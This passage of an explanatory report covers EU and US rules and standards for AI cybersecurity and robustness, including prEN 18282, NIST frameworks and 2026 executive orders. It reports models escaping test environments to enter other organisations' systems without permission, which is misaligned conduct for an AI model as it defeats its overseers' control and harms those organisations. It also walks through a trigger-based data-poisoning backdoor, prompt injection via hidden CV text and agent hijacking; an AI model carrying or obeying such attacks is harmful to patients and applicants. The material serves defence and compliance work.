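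The supporting standards are also late for companies that want to prepare. The first came out on 18 November 2026 and sets generic principles, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. More than 30 others are in preparation, including 17 that ETSI put up for approval in August (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*). The Commission's examples of covered products include door locks, routers, browsers and password managers, but no AI models.

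### Hospitals, certificates and the 2026 revisions

NIS2 requires the hospital to manage its cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers, and to report significant incidents, whatever software it buys. Before it buys the chest-scan network, it should therefore ask who can alter the training data and how the supplier would notify it of an attack. These questions matter most until August 2028, when the AI Act's duties for such products begin.

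The Cybersecurity Act lets the EU create certification schemes for technology products, services and processes. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under a scheme cited in the Official Journal is presumed to conform with the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, as far as the certificate covers it. The first scheme, EUCC, applies to products such as smart cards and chips. A certificate for the chip that runs a neural network would not show whether someone had tampered with the network's training data.

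On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act and amending NIS2. The Commission's *EU cybersecurity policies* describes the NIS2 changes as simplification: clearer rules on which country supervises a company, less duplication in collecting ransomware data, and easier supervision of companies that work across borders. In May, member states generally welcomed the plan to keep certification voluntary but questioned some of the deadlines for developing schemes, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026). In October, they agreed a position on a separate proposal to simplify cyber incident reporting, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

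The most disputed part of the new Cybersecurity Act concerns foreign suppliers. Under the original proposal, the Commission could have designated whole countries as cybersecurity risks, and suppliers with ties to those countries could have lost access to essential infrastructure. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026), citing Politico, reports that member states have dropped that power for fear of Chinese retaliation. The EU could still restrict individual companies. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), the proposal would give mobile operators at most 36 months to remove listed suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. An operator that builds its network management around one foreign company's AI system would therefore risk having to remove it, and robustness tests cannot measure that risk.

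None of this is law yet. Tar and Newman (2026) reported in *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* that votes are provisionally scheduled for January 2027 in the European Parliament's industry committee and for March in the full Parliament.

### Using the Cyber Resilience Act to comply with the AI Act

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which Springlex's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) reproduces, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it satisfies three conditions:

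1. The product meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements.
2. The maker's procedures for handling vulnerabilities meet that Act's requirements too.
3. The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates that the product reaches the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act.

The third condition matters most for AI, although the short summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) could leave readers thinking that the first two are enough. Without the third, the job-ranking chatbot could qualify with encrypted storage, secure logins and regular updates, even if nobody had checked whether an outsider could tamper with its training data.

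The preambles to both laws address attacks on AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77*, the risk assessment for such a product should consider attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the AI system. The Cyber Resilience Act's preamble names data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A declaration of conformity is usually a short form that identifies the product and lists the laws and standards it meets, so it is poorly suited to demonstrating compliance. An inspector should ask for the test reports behind it.

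Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act does not cover accuracy and robustness, so complying with that Act is no defence if a recruiter's stray comment misleads the chatbot. The provider must also meet the AI Act's other requirements, such as those on logs and human oversight.

The dates do not quite match either. The law firm Hannes Snellman lists 11 December 2027 as the day Article 12 starts to apply, nine days after the AI Act's duties for Annex III uses begin. A provider that launches a chatbot on 3 December must show compliance with Article 15(5) in some other way, at least until 11 December.

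The AI Act generally determines who assesses the system, so the provider can assess the chatbot's cybersecurity itself. Products that the Cyber Resilience Act classes as important or critical are an exception. Software that manages a telecoms network, for example, is classed as important. If it is also a high-risk AI system that the provider could assess alone under the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure can still require an outside check of its cybersecurity.

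### The steps in prEN 18282

CEN and CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to fill in the details of Article 15(5). They submitted it to enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date, and plan to publish it on 12 January 2027. The German enquiry closed on 15 July. The standard will have no legal effect until the finished version appears in the Official Journal.

Under the draft, the provider starts by describing the system and ends by documenting test results. The examples below show what the supplier of the chest-scan network might record at each step.

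| Step | Possible entry for the chest-scan network |
|---|---|
| Circumstances | Three partner hospitals supply training scans, and the supplier retrains the network each month |
| Vulnerabilities | The network learns from labels that nobody at the supplier checks |
| Threats | Someone with access to a partner's archive changes the labels |
| Risks | Missed tumours, with a low probability but severe harm |
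| Measures | Checks on new scans, and limits on who can change a label |
| Tests | Poison a copy of the training data on purpose and see whether the checks catch it |
| Documentation | The reasoning and results from every step, plus information for the hospital in the instructions for use |

The draft has separate clauses on vulnerabilities and threats, and requires the provider to link them to each other and to the measures against them. This should help an inspector notice gaps, such as a provider listing label tampering as a threat but having no measure against it. A mandatory annex lists AI-specific assets, which makes it harder for a provider to forget one.

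Separate clauses cover tests for poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and exploitation of the model, as well as red-team tests, in which people play the attacker. For adversarial tests, the provider must consider how much the attacker knows. Someone who has the network's weights can calculate which small change to an input will fool it, whereas an outsider may have to try many changes and observe the outputs. A report that covers only attackers without the weights is of little use if the weights are available online.

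The draft standard, prEN 18282, covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. If an attacker uses a stolen password to replace the chest-scan network with a faulty one, much of the defence falls outside the draft. Article 15(5) has no such limit, so a provider that follows the standard fully will still need evidence about passwords, servers and software updates. Work done under the Cyber Resilience Act can supply this evidence for the installed chatbot, but the supplier of the chest-scan network would have to draw on its work under medical device law.

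### Data poisoning in five stages

Article 15(5) calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The draft applies these five stages to each kind of attack, beginning with data poisoning.

Suppose an attacker gets into a partner hospital's archive, picks 40 scans that show tumours, adds a faint grey square to one corner of each and changes their labels to "no action". The supplier then trains the network on 20,000 scans, including these 40. The network may learn that the square means "no action". If it does, it will still read ordinary scans as well as before, so tests of accuracy and noise won't detect the problem. But anyone who can add the square to a patient's scan can hide that patient's tumour.

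To prevent this, the supplier could accept scans only over authenticated connections, require two people to approve any change to a label, and keep a digital fingerprint of every file so that later changes can be detected. None of these steps would stop a dishonest employee from mislabeling the scans when first labeling them.

Under CEN and CENELEC's broad definition, detection can rely on monitoring, the system's behaviour or features of the data, and can take place during or after training. For example, the supplier might ask a radiologist to check the labels of 500 scans chosen at random. The chance of including at least one of the 40 poisoned scans is about 64 per cent. The radiologist would have to check about 1,440 scans to raise it to 95 per cent. It would take less work to start with scans whose label differs from the output of a second network, trained without that hospital's data.

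Once the supplier finds a poisoned scan, it has to respond before it knows the full extent of the attack. It could return every customer to an older version of the network, stop accepting data from the affected archive and tell hospitals which patients' scans to read again.

Fixing the problem takes longer than it would in an ordinary program. Deleting the 40 scans does not change the network, because its weights already reflect them. The supplier has to retrain from a version trained without the poisoned data, then test the result on ordinary scans and on scans with the grey square. If the supplier updates the network each month by training the previous version further, it needs a record of the data used to train each version. Without that record, it may have to retrain from scratch.

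In the draft, "control" means limiting, containing or managing the consequences of an attack over time. The hospital could have a radiologist reread one in ten scans marked "no action", or about 950 a year. If the attacker hid the tumours of 20 patients, the radiologist would have an 88 per cent chance of rereading at least one of those scans. On average, 18 of the 20 patients would still have gone home without treatment before anyone raised the alarm, so control cannot replace the earlier stages.

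The draft's definition of data poisoning is wider than the Act's. Article 15(5) refers to the training data, while CEN and CENELEC also include data that a system looks up while in use. Suppose the job-ranking chatbot consults an online guide to universities, and someone edits the guide to praise a college that does not exist. The false entry can move an applicant up the list even though nobody has changed the training data or given the chatbot an instruction. The wider definition is better because many chatbots now depend on documents that their makers do not control.

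### Passing the test, or justifying something else

CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. But the draft's clause on acceptance criteria takes up only part of page 39, which also contains the clause on red-team testing and the start of the one on documentation. That is enough space for a few general rules, but hardly enough for a threshold for each type of attack. The draft covers threats to generative AI, including large language models, in about a page.

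A usable criterion for the chest-scan network might require the provider's checks to detect poisoning in at least 95 of 100 trials when a tester poisons 40 of 20,000 scans from a single source. If the provider chooses the attack, its size and the threshold, it can choose an attack that its checks already catch, just as providers can pick a robustness threshold that is easy to meet under ISO/IEC 24029.

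The third principle in the draft's introduction also lets a provider use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies them in the technical documentation. This leeway makes sense because methods for securing AI change quickly, and a technique designed for small image classifiers may not work on a large language model. A small company that licenses a model might also be unable to inspect the training data.

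A provider could replace the difficult parts of the standard with something weaker and still claim to follow it, and therefore claim the presumption of conformity. An authority could challenge the justification, but the two would then be arguing about what is "reasonably attainable", which is the kind of dispute a harmonised standard should prevent.

It is also unclear how much force the principle has. Under ISO and IEC's drafting rules, which CEN and CENELEC largely share, an introduction cannot contain requirements, and "may" expresses permission while "can" expresses possibility. The draft states the principle in its introduction and uses "can". A strict inspector might conclude that the principle describes what providers are able to do without permitting them to depart from a requirement. CEN and CENELEC should move it into the main text and specify that a provider may replace a measure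 only if the system passes the same test. The supplier in the example above could then use any method to find the poisoned scans, provided it found them in 95 trials out of 100.

### ETSI's baseline standard

Companies that do not want to wait for prEN 18282 can use EN 304 223, ETSI's standard on baseline cybersecurity for AI models and systems. Hall explains in *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI* that it grew out of a British government code of practice. ETSI first published the text as a technical specification. It held the enquiry on the European version from 25 September to 24 November 2025, according to its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), and has since adopted that version as a European Standard.

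EN 304 223 has 13 principles spread over five stages: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. They include assessing threats, protecting the supply chain, documenting data and prompts, testing, monitoring the system's behaviour, and disposing of data and models safely. The standard covers AI systems whether or not they are high-risk, and divides the work among developers, the organisations that operate the system and those that look after the data. This division is useful in the poisoning example, where the partner hospital holds the archive, the supplier trains the network and another hospital uses it.

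A buyer could include EN 304 223 in a tender for almost any AI system and ask each bidder how it meets the 13 principles. The European draft covers particular attacks in more detail, with five stages for each, and has an annex that matches its clauses to the AI Act. US companies may prefer to start from NIST's Cyber AI Profile.

EN 304 223 is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request for AI Act standards to CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI developed this one separately. *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, from Management Solutions, calls it a "harmonized framework". That is fair in the everyday sense that many organisations can share it, but it does not mean that EN 304 223 is a harmonised standard under EU law. A contract can still make the standard binding, and a provider can include the results of applying it in its technical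 documentation as evidence.

### Weaknesses that nobody can patch

The Cyber Resilience Act responds to insecure devices. *Understanding the regulatory approach of the Cyber Resilience Act* describes how vulnerabilities in connected products are widespread and often unpatched, and how the market failed to correct them. An engineer can usually find the faulty code in ordinary software, correct it, send out an update and confirm that the attack no longer works, but a neural network that misreads an altered scan has no faulty line of code to correct.

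The two-input network used earlier to explain formal proofs shows the difficulty. It answers "refer" if its margin is positive. For all the inputs below, written as (x₁, x₂), the margin is 2x₁ − x₂ − 1. An attacker can reverse the network's answer by changing the inputs from (1.0, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.7), which lowers the margin to −0.1. If an engineer patches the network to subtract 0.8 instead of 1, the margin at (0.8, 0.7) rises to 0.1 and this attack fails. But the margin at (0.7, 0.5) also rises from −0.1 to 0.1. If those inputs belong to a healthy patient, the network now refers that patient to a specialist unnecessarily. The attacker can also still succeed by changing each input by slightly more than 0.23, instead of 0.17. Retraining a large network raises the same problem, except that nobody can list all the answers that have changed.

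The Cyber Resilience Act bans known exploitable vulnerabilities only "where applicable" and ties the ban to the maker's risk assessment. Without these qualifications, the ban would keep most image classifiers off the market, because researchers know how to fool them. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that makers can show compliance in different ways where a requirement is incompatible with the nature of the product. Orrick is discussing complex systems with parts that are difficult to modify, but a provider of a neural network could make a similar argument. The provider might also use that argument to excuse weaknesses it could have reduced.

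In *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (2023), ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argued that AI is essentially software, so existing standards for information security and quality management can address many of the risks if companies get guidance on applying them to AI. It also found gaps, for example in tracing where data came from, and called for analysis of each system. The argument for existing standards is convincing for the archive in the poisoning example, because better access control, which security teams have understood for decades, would have kept the attacker out.

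*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says that the Act's cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system, of which the model is only one part. A provider can therefore compensate for a weak model with other protections, such as a filter on the inputs or a person who checks the outputs. But the report also says that current methods for securing models are limited, and concludes that some AI technologies may not be ready for high-risk uses unless providers add controls that demonstrably work.

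The Joint Research Centre has the better answer because it recognises that a system may need to be kept off the market. If the chest-scan network will always be vulnerable to small changes in a scan, the supplier can restrict who can alter scans between the scanner and the network, and test whether that restriction holds. If the job-ranking chatbot still follows hidden instructions in CVs despite every filter, its provider cannot restrict access in the same way, because applicants write the CVs. Employers should then not let it rank applicants on its own, even with a documented justification.

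Security rules can help even where a patch is impossible, but the reporting deadlines need adjusting. The deadline for the final report starts to run only when a corrective or mitigating measure is available. If a maker finds neither, the authorities receive an early warning and a notification and can ask for an interim report, but the maker does not have to file a final report. The authorities may therefore learn least about the weaknesses that makers cannot fix. Requiring a report on unresolved weaknesses by a fixed date, perhaps three months after the first warning, would close this gap.

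## Following US guidance since the 2023 executive order was revoked

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the largest AI models to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. Some older laws still apply to AI. The chest-scan network, for example, would need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration as a medical device. But a company that wants federal advice on AI robustness will mostly find voluntary guidance.

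### What the 2023 order required

An executive order directs federal agencies and can bind private companies only through a power Congress has given the president. Most of Order 14110 was addressed to agencies, according to *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies.

| Part of the order | Legal power behind it | Delivered before revocation | What followed |
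|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report on their largest models | Defense Production Act of 1950 | First reports in early 2024, and a proposed rule for quarterly ones | No final rule |
| Cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A proposed rule | No final rule |
| NIST writes guidelines on generative AI and red-team tests | The president's authority over agencies, and NIST's own statutes | Guidance on generative AI and secure software, test software, and drafts on misuse | NIST kept most of it in use |
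| Agencies manage the risks of the AI they use | The president's authority over agencies, and statutes on government AI | A memorandum to all agencies in March 2024 | A new memorandum replaced it in April 2025 |

The reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which are the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs. For a language model, engineers estimate this number by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes out just above the line:

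6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁶

With 16 trillion tokens, it would fall just below the threshold, and the developer would not have had to report it. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered computing clusters able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

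Developers above the computing threshold had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and the results of red-team tests. Anyone who wilfully withholds information required under the Defense Production Act risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. But the order didn't require models to reach any particular result, so a developer could report terrible test results and still comply. The threshold also had little to do with robustness, since the chest-scan network would probably need less than a millionth of that computing power and could still miss tumours.

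NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions* lists the agency's tasks, which included guidelines on generative AI, secure software development and synthetic content. NIST met most of its deadlines. By July 2024 it had published a Generative AI Profile, which applies its risk framework to systems such as chatbots, and Dioptra, free software for testing how well models withstand attacks. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) lists other agencies' actions by then, including giving more than 80 research teams access to computing and other AI resources.

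Revoking the order did not withdraw these documents. Trump's replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told agencies to review their actions under the old order for conflicts with the new policy. Separately, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to develop a framework for managing AI risks and to support standards for trustworthy AI, and no president can repeal that law alone. In mid-2026, a NIST division chief still presented the Generative AI Profile and Dioptra as current work (Schlenoff, *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*, 2026).

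### Using the AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the source of the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI described earlier, divides the work into four functions. These contain 72 outcomes between them. An American hospital that wanted to use the chest-scan network might go through them like this:

- **Govern.** The hospital decides who is responsible for the network and what happens when it breaks down. One outcome in NIST's text, GOVERN 6.2, asks for contingency processes for failures in high-risk systems from outside suppliers. The hospital could arrange for radiologists to read every scan themselves.
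- **Map.** It writes down what the network is for, who will use it and in what setting. MAP 1.1 also asks for its possible effects on individuals and communities.
- **Measure.** It tests the network, or gets test results from the supplier, and records them.
- **Manage.** It decides whether to go ahead, deals with the largest risks first and makes sure that staff can switch the network off.

MEASURE 2.5 is the outcome closest to robustness. It calls for developers to demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and to record how far its performance extends beyond the conditions in which they built it. For the chest-scan network, the hospital might file a report showing that it correctly classifies 94 per cent of clear scans and 88 per cent of noisy ones. The report would also note that the supplier trained it on adults at three hospitals and never tested it on children. MEASURE 2.6,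 on safety, adds that the system should be able to fail safely, so the hospital could include a test of whether the network rejects a child's scan or classifies it anyway.

A hospital that does this work honestly will know much more about its network than one that only reads the brochure. But no organisation can fail MEASURE 2.5, because it specifies no perturbation, sample size or threshold, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate. If noise cut the accuracy from 94 to 60 per cent, the hospital could record the drop, accept it and still say that it uses the framework. It could also skip MEASURE 2.5 altogether, because NIST does not intend the framework as a checklist. NIST issues no certificates for the framework, so it does not back any supplier's claim to be "NIST certified" for AI risk management.

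An auditor can still find that a company's conduct contradicts its documents. If the hospital's policy rules out any network that loses more than 7 points under noise, and the hospital uses one that loses 10, it has violated a policy that the framework prompted it to write. A buyer should therefore ask a supplier for its risk tolerance and its test results, since the statement "we follow the AI RMF" includes neither.

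The framework is due for revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework as future work in March 2026, and Schlenoff's slides a few months later linked to the first edition of January 2023. Removing these references would not change the outcomes on reliability and security, but it could affect those on bias. A contract that refers to the framework should therefore name the edition.

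NIST has also mapped the framework to ISO standards. One of its first two mappings was to ISO/IEC 23894, on AI risk management, and NIST based it on the final draft of that standard. A company can use the mapping to see which of its existing documents it can reuse. But ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance, like the framework itself, so neither document sets requirements that a company could fail to meet. NIST also planned a mapping to ISO/IEC 42001, which does contain requirements. A match in that mapping would show only that the two texts cover the same subject, so an auditor would still have to check the company's processes against the wording of ISO/IEC 42001.

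### Testing agreements and the June 2026 order

The Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute within NIST to test advanced models. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The earlier testing agreements with companies continued in renegotiated form, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). In May 2026 the government signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

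These agreements give CAISI access to models before and after release and waive the companies' terms of service, which normally forbid users to break a model's safeguards. CAISI shares its results with the developer in confidence so that the developer can improve the safeguards. CAISI cannot block a release, and customers cannot demand to see its report. A supplier's claim that CAISI tested its model is therefore weak unless the supplier also says what CAISI tested and found.

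CAISI tests the robustness of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as answering messages or booking travel. It has built a simulated office, with email and thousands of invented files, to see whether an attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a file, as the applicant did with white text in a CV. CAISI's automated system keeps changing its attacks, building on those that come closest to working, and records how much effort it needs to break each model. NIST reports that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist an attacker who adapts in this way.

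CAISI also found Chinese models far easier to hijack than American ones. That may well be true, but outsiders should be able to repeat the comparison, because CAISI's tasks include promoting American AI abroad and tracking competition with China. CAISI has published an improved version of its earlier test code, which helps them do so.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump set up a separate process for models with advanced hacking abilities. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. This period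 was 90 days in a draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

A developer could work out for itself whether it had crossed the 2023 order's threshold, but under the 2026 order it has to ask. Measuring what a model can do makes more sense than counting operations, because a smaller model may be better at hacking. Keeping the test questions secret is easy to defend, since they might help criminals, but keeping the rules of the procedure secret is harder to defend. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework and sued to obtain it, and the government released 132 pages. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus, who received a copy, described the contents as only "very partly" revealed (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation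 framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Unless the government publishes more, buyers can learn little from hearing that a model has been through the process.

NIST has a smaller part in this process than it had in 2023. The order requires the agencies in charge to consult the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, but the National Security Agency makes the decision about each model. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) highlights that consultation for members as the part of the order most relevant to standards.

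### Newer guidance on agents, security and evaluation

NIST has meanwhile started several projects to fill the gaps in its framework, which it wrote before AI agents were in wide use. CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. *New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems* (Collins, 2026) lists its priorities as industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. A bank that receives a payment order from an agent, for example, needs to know whose agent it is and what the owner has allowed it to do.

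By mid-2026 there were still no consensus standards for agents, as Schlenoff acknowledged. NIST's Jesse Dunietz said in May that the standards community had "barely got our hands around" how to measure the earlier, predictive systems, which most organisations still use (GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, 2026). Suppliers therefore cannot yet claim that their agents meet an agreed American standard.

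NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers three areas: securing an organisation's AI systems, using AI to defend the organisation, and thwarting attackers who use AI. The hospital would use the first to ask who can change the chest-scan network's training data, the second to decide whether AI should scan its logs for intruders, and the third to prepare for fake emails that imitate its director. The profile covers more than the European draft prEN 18282, which deals only with attacks on AI systems, but a company cannot use the profile to claim a presumption of conformity with any law.

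Companies can take names and categories of attacks from a draft report that NIST (2026) released on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The report sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, with a particular focus on agents. If two suppliers used these categories, a buyer could at least see whether each had tested for poisoned data.

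TEVV-Athlon is the most ambitious of the new texts for people who test AI systems. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced the draft on 7 August and invited comments until 6 October. The draft sets out a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

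Like an athletics competition, a TEVV-Athlon evaluation consists of events. Each event uses tools to collect data on particular areas of performance, called blocks (UMBC's *NIST asks feedback on its TEVV-Athlon framework*). The hospital could choose robustness to image noise as one block and the radiologists' response to the network as another. In one event, the network might read 2,000 noisy scans while a script, the tool in this case, counts the errors. In a second event, ten radiologists might read 100 scans with the network's advice, some of it wrong, while an observer records how often they notice the wrong advice.

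The second event could reveal a problem that the first cannot. If the network gives wrong advice on 12 scans in 100 and the radiologists correct 9 of them, 3 errors reach patients. If the radiologists are tired and correct only 4, 8 errors reach patients, although the network has not changed. ISO/IEC 24029 covers only the network, so an evaluation that includes the radiologists would be a good addition.

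With TEVV-Athlon, as with the older framework, users set the pass mark themselves. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, sees its flexibility as an advantage over checklists. That flexibility is useful to a hospital that wants to understand its own risks, but it is a drawback for a buyer comparing two suppliers, as are the user-set thresholds in ISO/IEC 24029.

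NIST has also begun to offer common tests through its AI Technology Evaluation platform, which grades models in selected areas using data that only NIST holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Developers cannot train their models on this data, so the grades should be easier to compare. NIST is drafting guidance on measuring "uplift", meaning how much better people perform a task with a model's help. It released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for comment on 24 November.

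### "Super intelligence" and the accord of September 2026

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) that the term covers everything in the existing legal definition of AI. A federal tender for an "SI system" may therefore be for a spam filter, even though AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds.

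*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition. Existing statutes and contracts keep the old term until Congress changes the law. Some agencies still wrote "AI" in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). NIST now describes its "SI Program" but gives the address of its "AI RMF Team" on the same page. A search for American guidance should therefore include both terms.

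On the same day, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed to let CAISI test its models in May, did not sign. The two-page accord calls for four layers of control over the most advanced models (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outsider checks it again, and a committee of independent board members oversees all three.

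The original text had no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The last column of the table suggests what an outsider could ask to see.

| Deadline | Commitment | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's powers, and whom it reports to |
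| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, fee and access to models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | The published plan |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | The standards, with any thresholds |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | The committee's conclusions |

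On this timetable, the auditors will start work up to a month before the minimum standards exist. This need not be a serious problem, since an experienced auditor could help a company write better standards. But someone who helps write a standard and then audits against it is partly checking their own work. It would be better for one firm to advise and another to audit.

These are also internal standards. Each of the six companies can write its own, so a model could meet one company's standard and fail another's. The accord says that its signatories will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so a shared text may come later. For now, passing an external audit under the White House accord could mean only that the auditor found the company following its own standard. The accord sets no binding deadline for the auditors to finish, and the companies promised only to "aim" for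 the board meeting.

Under one of the controls, companies are to make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. An auditor could test this commitment by placing a model in a sealed environment with a deliberate gap and counting how often the model goes through it.

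Mascellino reports that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the terms similarly. The accord provides for no fine if a company misses a deadline, but the company will face embarrassment and perhaps an angry president, who has other ways to put pressure on it.

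The task force that met the companies adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, and its purpose includes preventing "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The accord states that turning its measures into law may one day make sense.

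### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

Federal purchasing is probably the strongest route. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies are run, told them to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, and stop using any system that does not comply. The agency is responsible for these duties, but a veterans' hospital that buys the chest-scan network would pass many of them to the supplier through the contract. NIST plans to advise agencies on using its framework for this purpose, according to Schlenoff.

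A supplier that lies about its compliance can then be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for payment. In cybersecurity, for example, defence contracts require many suppliers to implement a set of NIST security controls, which would otherwise be only guidance to them, and to report a score with a maximum of 110. The contractor MORSECORP reported 104. A consultant later put the true figure at minus 142, but the company left the old score in place for almost a year. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million. If a contract required a robustness test under MEASURE 2.5 and set a threshold, an invented result could lead to the same kind of claim.

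State laws give the framework force in other ways:

- Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, protects a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's Generative AI Profile or a similar recognised framework. Penalties otherwise reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot put right.
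- Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires those who let AI control critical infrastructure to write a risk policy that takes account of NIST's framework, the ISO standard for AI management systems or another recognised framework.
- California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, does not name NIST's framework. It makes large developers publish how they incorporate national and international standards, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation.

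The Texas law gives legal weight to a document that NIST wrote under the revoked order. The defence it offers is narrow, because the Act mainly bans deliberate misuse, such as building a system to discriminate unlawfully. A supplier whose network performs badly on noisy inputs would seldom need it. California's law keeps the 2023 order's computing threshold, applying to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

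Colorado's AI Act of 2024 named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as benchmarks for companies that use AI in important decisions such as hiring. The legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026 under pressure to rewrite it, so a company should check the current text before relying on either one. A December 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a Justice Department group to challenge state AI laws like this one in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, though, so companies have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

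Private contracts work much like federal ones. A hospital could require its supplier to document MEASURE 2.5 with at least 2,000 scans and a drop of no more than 7 points. The supplier can fail that requirement because the hospital has added the numbers that NIST left out.

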